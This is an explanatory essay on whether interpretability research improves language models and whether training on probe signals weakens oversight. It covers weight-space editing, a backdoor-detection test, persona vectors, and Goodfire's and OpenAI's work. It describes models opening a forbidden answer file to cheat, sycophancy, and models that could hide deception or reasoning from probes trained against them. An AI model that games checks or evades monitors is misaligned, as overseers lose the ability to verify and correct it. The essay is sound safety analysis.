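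Potts's example of positional encodings is weaker if interpretability means studying a model's internals. Rotary encoding, now the most common scheme, came from a mathematical requirement that attention depend on the distance between two tokens. Another well-known scheme, ALiBi, came from testing models on texts longer than those they had trained on.

Orgad and colleagues also credit interpretability with inspiring representation fine-tuning, which trains a small change to a model's activations and leaves its weights alone. Wu, Arora and colleagues developed it in 2024 from experiments that swapped activations to find out what information a model uses. They reported that it trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA and did better on common-sense questions but worse on arithmetic. This shows that a research technique can become a training method, but developers already had efficient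 ways to fine-tune a model.

### How far the influence reaches

Anyone can pick favourable examples, so a systematic count is more informative. Mosbach and colleagues attempted one in *From Insights to Actions*, starting with papers from two leading language processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, then adding the work those papers cited and the work that cited them. They measured how often people outside interpretability and analysis cited work in the field, and how central that work was to the citation network.

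The researchers Orgad and colleagues surveyed said that interpretability mattered for progress and that they relied on its findings and vocabulary. Orgad and colleagues nevertheless call its influence mainly conceptual, because in most citations researchers don't credit it with changing training, architecture or evaluation.

The count probably misses some practical influence, because companies don't publish everything they use and the conference papers stop in 2023, the year of the attention-sink paper. But people who answer a survey about interpretability may like it more than most. The study also includes analysis done entirely from outside the model, so work on internals accounts for only part of the total influence.

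Meanwhile, the largest gains came from work other than interpretability. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measured only how well they predicted text. They concluded that developers had been making models too big for the amount of data they used. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and over four times as much training text, beat the 280-billion-weight Gopher using about the same amount of computation for training, and scored about seven points higher on MMLU. The same year, OpenAI trained a model on people's preferences, and raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model with over 100 times as many weights. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6%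 to 71.0%.

None of these required an account of what happens inside the network, although Hoffmann and colleagues' measurements would count as interpretability under Potts's broad definition. Orgad and colleagues, who want interpretability to guide design, acknowledge that current improvements come largely from trial and error.

### When one model edits another

In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) seemed to show that understanding a model could lead directly to improving it. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, better at mathematics without the usual training. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

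The small model has a known tendency to get stuck repeating the same few lines, and on 93% of the problems it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens without giving an answer, as Barry (2026) explains in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*. After the edit, this happened on 33%. The share of problems it finished rose by 60 points and its accuracy by 40, so finishing more problems could explain the gain without any improvement in its mathematics. It also got better at following instructions, which loops had been disrupting too. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, the score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. Takehi and colleagues accept that such an edit can remove an obstacle to an ability but can't add an ability the model lacks.

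Astra had up to 50 rounds in which it could run Python, inspect the weights and try the model on practice questions. It found that the model's activations shift in a consistent direction during a loop. It then changed the feed-forward blocks in layers 15 and 19 so that their outputs point the opposite way. This is close to subtracting a steering direction, but the change is permanent because it is made in the weights.

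Finding that direction did diagnose the problem, and the result for Gemma is what one would expect if the diagnosis was right. Choosing exactly which weights to change was mostly search, which took Astra about eight hours and 28 rounds. Barry points out that this part is a linear program, a standard kind of problem in which the goal and the limits are simple sums. Ordinary software solved it in a few minutes and changed only an eighth as many weights. He also found that a steering vector does the same job.

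*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) replaces the language model with a fixed procedure that measures how activations differ between normal and faulty behaviour, calculates an edit, and undoes it if tests don't improve. The procedure picked a suitable repair in 83% of cases, compared with 33% for a language model with 27 billion weights and the same tools. That language model is much weaker than Astra, but the result suggests that a good part of the method is routine calculation once someone knows what to measure.

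An edit can also succeed with hardly any diagnosis. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a model proposes edits to its own weights, and a program checks each one on practice questions. One version kept any edit that added even one correct answer in total across two batches of 32 questions. Some edits will pass such a test by luck. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out more generally that an edit which improves a benchmark may have come from search rather than understanding.

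Within days, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute retested parts of the report in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, but they didn't rerun the edit to Qwen. They cite an audit by Curtis Pyke, who found that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, the rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. If a different setting prevents many of the loops, changing it would be a simpler alternative to the edit, since it takes seconds and needs no knowledge of the weights. Other researchers can check this because Takehi and colleagues released the complete logs of their experiments, as Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming*.

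Goworek and colleagues did confirm the more surprising result that Astra could write the weights of a working network for a simple version of the game Breakout, given only its rules and code. Astra did this in one reply, with no chance to test the network. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, against 25 for a trained network in the original report, though that network was probably poorly trained. Two AI models later translated one of Astra's networks back into an ordinary program that chose the same move in all 49,189 situations tested. Astra used its understanding of the game, rather than of a model, to devise a strategy and write it as weights.

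The method did much worse when there was no simple strategy to write down. Astra's networks averaged about 50% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits. Comparing each picture with the average picture of each digit scored 82%, and ordinary training scored 97%. Language is more like handwriting than Breakout in this respect, as Sutton's Bitter Lesson would suggest.

Astra also had limited success interpreting trained networks. It could identify where objects appeared in unfamiliar games but mostly missed how the games worked. In all ten attempts, it correctly identified which of two small language models someone had deliberately corrupted during training, but it never found the phrase that triggered the bad behaviour. In the original report, it couldn't identify which of two models was sycophantic from their weights alone, but it could after inspecting their attention patterns.

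Later comparisons don't suggest that weight editing will soon replace training. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, gave leading models 42 tasks and concluded that these models "cannot yet patch language models". *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that completed edits roughly matched fine-tuning, partly because the editing models had some prior knowledge of the task. It concludes that editing "adds legibility, not accuracy", meaning that a person can see in the weights what the edit does.

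Human interpretability research may still deserve some credit for Astra's success. Fazl Barez of Oxford University told Hindustan Times, in *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, that the ability probably came from training on earlier experiments by people. While examining small language models, Astra multiplied weight matrices together to find heads that copy earlier text. Elhage and colleagues had used the same method, which was not in Astra's instructions.

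### Which came first

With both induction heads and attention sinks, people built a better model without understanding it, studied what it had learned, and used some of what they found in the next design. Transformers developed induction heads in training, without anyone designing them, and researchers found them in models that were already good at using earlier text. Attention heads learned to use the first token as a sink years before anyone explained why, and models improved enormously in the meantime.

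The more moderate claim, that fixes based on causes take fewer resources or last longer, may still hold. The attention-sink remedy is good evidence for it, since it took almost no extra resources, worked on several families of models and led designers to change the attention formula. The edit to Qwen is weaker evidence until someone compares it with better sampling settings and ordinary fine-tuning that use the same resources. Each success concerned a single, fairly simple mechanism, such as copying a repeated name, ignoring irrelevant text or getting out of a loop. Researchers have yet to show that they can improve a model's judgement or honesty this way, and it isn't obvious that these depend on any one mechanism.

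## Does using interpretability to improve models make them harder to check?

If researchers try to make a model more honest by changing its internals, they will need a way to check whether they succeeded. They could reuse the probe that first detected the dishonesty, but if they trained the model to lower that probe's reading, the reading may have dropped without the model becoming more honest.

### The exam that became a lesson

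A teacher can test what students know with questions they have never seen. If the teacher drills the class on those questions beforehand, their marks will rise, but nobody can tell whether the students understand the subject better or have memorised the answers. Machine learning researchers hold back part of their data from training for the same reason.

A probe for deception measures it indirectly, by detecting a pattern in the activations that went along with deception in the researchers' examples. Training that penalises the pattern might make the model less deceptive, or it might change the pattern and leave the deception. Several groups have found that training against a probe can leave the probe unable to detect a property the model still has, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

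The detector in the earlier example shows what this could cost. It raised an alarm for 80% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones, and 10% of all models were misaligned. Suppose developers train every flagged model until the alarm stops. If this really corrects a fraction f of the misaligned models that the detector flagged, the share of all models that are still misaligned is

0.1 × (1 − 0.8f)

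That is 2% if the training corrects all of them, 6% if it corrects half and 10% if it corrects none. The detector flags nothing in all three cases, so the developers can't use it to judge how well the training worked.

They could instead discard each flagged model and start again. As in the earlier example, about 2.3% of the models that pass would then be misaligned. Training against the detector does better only if it corrects more than about 96% of the misaligned models that it stops the detector from flagging. But discarding is expensive, since the detector would flag one model in eight, and more than a third of those flags would be false alarms.

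### From diagnosis to direct training

Developers can use an internal signal without training on it. The more directly they optimise it, the less a clean reading tells them afterwards.

| Use | What developers do with the signal | Value of a clean reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Read it to find a fault, then fix the fault by other means | Almost unchanged |
| Data selection | Remove training examples that would raise it | Somewhat lower, because harmful examples that it misses stay in |
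| Choosing among trained models | Keep the model with the best reading | Lower, because every model they keep has passed |
| Direct training | Reward the model for a better reading | Possibly none without a safeguard |

Anthropic's investigation of the model that answered English questions in Russian was a case of diagnosis, because nobody rewarded the model for producing different descriptions of its activations. In September 2026, Ai2, the research institute that makes the Olmo models, described a Goodfire project that combined diagnosis with data selection. Ai2 reported that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes without giving up the model's broader gains.

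Training a model directly on a detector's signal is riskier than using the detector to choose among models, because training uses the signal many more times. A developer who picks the best of ten models chooses once, and can be misled only if the detector happens to be wrong about one of the ten. Training makes many thousands of small adjustments, each of which can move the model further towards whatever the detector gets wrong.

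The categories can also overlap. If developers fix every fault a tool reveals and release the model once the tool reveals no more, they have in effect chosen among many versions of the model based on the tool's output.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, developed a method for the middle of this range in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. To find the one for sycophancy, researchers give a language model a short description of the trait, and it writes pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for flattering answers and the other for candid ones, along with questions to test them on. The vector is the average activation over the flattering answers minus the average over the candid ones. Chen and colleagues focused on sycophancy, hallucination and "evil" in two open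 models with seven or eight billion weights.

They used the vectors to screen training data before fine-tuning. For each example, they compared the answer in the data with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt. If h is the average activation over the answer in the data, h′ the average over the model's own answer and v the persona vector scaled to length 1, the example scores

(h − h′) · v

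A high score predicts that training on the example will push the model towards the trait, and datasets with higher average scores did tend to produce more of it. The method also found examples in real conversations that a language model reading the text had not flagged. For instance, answers to vague questions could encourage hallucination without containing an obvious falsehood.

Screening examples one at a time may not prevent the kind of sycophancy that Fel and colleagues studied. It comes from the overall pattern of a dataset rather than from any single example, so there may be no particular example to remove.

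Chen and colleagues also tried adding the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, there was less pressure during training to build it into the weights. Anthropic compared this to a vaccine. The models picked up less of the trait, and they kept more of their general ability than when researchers subtracted the vector after fine-tuning.

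Neither method rewards the model for a low score on the vector. But adding the vector during training interferes with what the model learns about that direction, so a developer shouldn't rely on the same vector to check the result. Chen and colleagues had a separate language model judge the finished model's answers, which gave them a measure that didn't depend on the vector.

### Goodfire's case for intentional design

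Goodfire wants interpretability to have a larger role in training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes ordinary training as an expensive process of guessing and checking. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and start again, hoping that their tests catch everything they care about. With "intentional design", they would look at what the model is about to learn from each example and decide which of those things it should learn.

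McGrath's example is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic and also teaches it to talk like a pirate. For each text, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how changes in the activations would affect the model's error. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to divide the gradient among features. If g is the gradient at a token, dᵢ the direction of feature i and aᵢ the feature's strength there, the feature's share is the average over the text of

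aᵢ (g · dᵢ)

The features' labels then suggest what the model would learn from the text, which in this case includes arithmetic, pirate talk and some things nobody asked for, such as an encouraging tone. If a user said they wished the model would stop talking like a pirate, developers could use that request to decide which changes to leave out. McGrath imagines that a language model with a written set of principles might eventually make such choices for every example.

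Anthropic's steering experiments showed that a feature's label doesn't reliably predict its effects, so leaving out a feature because of its label could have unexpected results. McGrath says that Goodfire's current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours, and that researchers still have much to learn about how the meaning of a model's components drifts during training.

### A probe that rewards honesty about facts

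Goodfire's main early example is its work on hallucinations, published as *Features as Rewards* (Prasad and colleagues, 2026). It is direct training, the most aggressive use in the table. Probes use a model's activations to detect claims it has probably made up. The model is then trained to correct or withdraw those claims, with rewards based on a probe's output instead of a person's fact-checking. *Features as Rewards* reports that a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights became 58% less likely to hallucinate, while doing about as well as before on standard tests.

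A model in training could lower a probe's reading by changing what it writes or by changing the activations that the probe measures. Goodfire guards against the second by running the reward probe on a copy of the original model with frozen weights, so only a change in the text can improve the reward. McGrath says that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training. More surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations when researchers applied it to the trained model.

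The frozen copy doesn't remove the risk completely. The trained model might learn to write false claims that the copy treats as true, and this may become more likely as it grows more capable than the copy. Researchers can check for this with hallucinations by comparing the claims with reliable sources, but they have no such reference for a model's hidden aims.

### Rewarding the right method

In November 2026 Goodfire extended the approach to cheating by models. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes how its researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. When training also lowered the reward whenever a probe detected cheating, the models almost never opened it. The effect carried over to chess problems, where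 a model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time and a model trained with it did so less than 1% of the time.

A developer could have stopped this cheating by recording which files the model opened, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe is necessary. But it is a good test of the method, because researchers can check the probe's results against whether the model opened the file. The models were about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Fel told Booth that he expects internal concepts to be easier to read in larger models, but this hasn't been tested.

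Fel and colleagues also distinguish what a model expresses from what it relies on. For example, a model that screens applications could be allowed to represent an applicant's gender as long as this doesn't affect its decision. They tested this kind of rule on pictures of birds. In the training set of 2,066 pictures, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the labels matched the background as well as they matched the bird. After ordinary training, the model was right only 51.6% of the time on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. When the researchers also penalised the background's influence on the answer, this rose to between 93% and 97.7%.

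With some of these penalties, the model could still represent the background and the original probe could still detect it. The penalties that gave the highest accuracy seem to have removed the information altogether. Losing the background does no harm in a bird classifier, but a chatbot has to recognise a dangerous request before it can refuse it. Penalising every internal sign of danger might therefore make a chatbot worse at refusing and harder to monitor.

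Fel and colleagues report that penalising reliance on agreement with the user reduced sycophancy in language models with 7 to 32 billion weights, without changing the training data. In another experiment, at the same level of usefulness, rewards from a frozen copy reduced harmful answers more than rewards from probes that the researchers kept updating. Using the frozen copy also left the trained model easier to monitor.

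To find out whether a concept is still readable after training, they check in up to five ways:

1. They reuse the original probe.
2. They fit a new probe of the same kind.
3. They fit a more flexible kind of probe.
4. They look in a different layer.
5. They have a separate model judge the input or output.

A new probe of the same kind worked in most settings. The original probe stayed largely reliable when training couldn't directly adjust activations to lower its reading. These results are encouraging, but fitting a new probe requires labelled examples from the trained model. Researchers can label backgrounds and flattery, but they can't confidently label a model's hidden deception, the case where developers would most need to know that a probe still worked. Fel and colleagues also warn that other problems might appear in larger models.

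### The critics and the proposed compromises

Amodei wanted to keep interpretability out of training so that it could serve as an independent check. Zvi Mowshowitz put the point more strongly in 2025, calling training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output. If they also train on the methods they use to see how the model reached that output, the model may learn to hide its reasoning, and developers may lose the means of noticing.

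The argument is strongest for deception. Developers who train against a hallucination probe can still check facts, and those who train against a cheating probe can still look at which files the model opened. But if a probe is the only evidence of a hidden aim, developers who train against it have nothing left to show them that the training went wrong. So training on internal signals is most dangerous when developers can't measure the behaviour in any other way.

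McGrath agrees that naive versions fail, but he thinks it would be premature to rule out the whole approach. He points to the frozen probe as a problem that looked fundamental until someone tried a fairly simple change. Nanda's discussion group gave another reason to take the risk, which is that training might stop clumsy deception before it becomes sophisticated.

As a compromise, McGrath suggests using some interpretability tools for training and reserving others for the final check. Tools for training have to need little compute because they run on every example. He would use sparse autoencoders and similar methods for training, and keep activation oracles and AI agents that investigate models for a slow, thorough examination before release.

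The earlier numbers show how much this could help. Suppose training against the first detector corrected only half of the flagged misaligned models, so that 6% of all models are still misaligned. If a second detector has the same error rates, makes its mistakes independently and raises no alarm, the probability of misalignment falls to

(0.06 × 0.2) / (0.06 × 0.2 + 0.94 × 0.95) ≈ 1.3%

If the training has also hidden the problem from the second detector, so that it catches only 5% of the misaligned models, the probability stays at 6%. McGrath acknowledges that one change in a model could defeat several tools, because many of them share assumptions about how networks represent concepts. One such assumption is superposition, which Cammarata's essay now disputes. McGrath is more hopeful about tools that make fewer assumptions, such as activation oracles, but he says that all such solutions are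 hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model.

Reserving a tool for the final check also takes discipline. If a model fails and the developers keep adjusting its training until a version passes, they are using the tool to choose among models. They could limit how much this weakens the check by recording every use of the tool, or by giving it to an outside organisation that reports only whether the model passed.

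### Whether understanding leaves less time

A reliable check could still arrive too late if the research behind it speeds up AI development. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this worry in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supported the research but didn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. If researchers found something that could make models much more capable, he wanted them to share it only with people committed to not using it that way. He accepted that secrecy would slow the research, and considered it much more important to stop publishing work aimed directly at greater capability.

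Shovelain and Mckernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, likewise argue that the research has both risks and benefits, and that researchers should weigh them when choosing projects and deciding whom to tell about them.

A discovery's effect on safety depends on whether it speeds up capability research or safety research more. Suppose that dangerous systems are 60 months away and adequate safety methods are 72 months away, a gap of 12 months. A discovery that makes capability research 2% faster and safety research 10% faster changes these times to about 58.8 and 65.5 months, which shrinks the gap to under 7 months. If the percentages are reversed, the times are about 54.5 and 70.6 months, and the gap grows to 16 months. Nobody knows the real percentages, but a discovery that brings dangerous systems sooner may still be worth making if it shrinks the gap.

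Interpretability's known effect on capabilities looks small so far, since the largest gains have come from other work. That could change if intentional design, which is meant to make training more effective, works as well as Goodfire hopes.

Supporters reply that more reliable models are also safer. In its essay on optimism, Goodfire expects the same tools to make AI systems more useful, more reliable and better aligned. This argument is convincing for a fault such as inventing drug doses. But people will also let a more reliable model work longer unsupervised and trust it with more, so its remaining faults can do more damage. Preventing cheating may likewise make a model more capable as well as more honest, because a model that copies answers during training doesn't learn to solve the problems.

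McGrath says Goodfire isn't trying to build superintelligence and doesn't want AI systems to reach it by improving themselves. He wants to extract scientific knowledge from specialised models, and to speed up alignment methods because other companies seem to be racing. But Goodfire can't fully control how others use its work. Booth reports that it publishes its research freely and rents its tools to other AI companies.

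### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse its models' internals with their own platform. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", according to the passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers to use in making safety improvements, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

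IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports, from Goodfire's announcement, that Goodfire's work with OpenAI centres on "model forensics", or analysing a model's internal computation during training to find known risks and unusual behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss. Goodfire will have access to internal signals from the training process.

Monitoring and debugging are forms of diagnosis, so they should do little to make a model's internal signals less reliable as a check. The quoted description doesn't specify what "alignment" involves. Goodfire could report a problem and OpenAI could change its data, or the two companies could train a model on its internal signals, as Goodfire has done with smaller models. The choice will affect how much anyone should trust the same tools if they later find no problems.

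It also matters who does the checking, because an organisation that helps to repair a model has a reason to find that the repair worked, whatever tools it uses. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting help with interpretability, but he thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

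Other assessors could provide the separate check. Apollo Research will examine whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. It can see records of interventions in training, which might show whether developers had used internal signals as a training target. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons and select the staff it speaks to. Other safety researchers say in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI replies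 that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.
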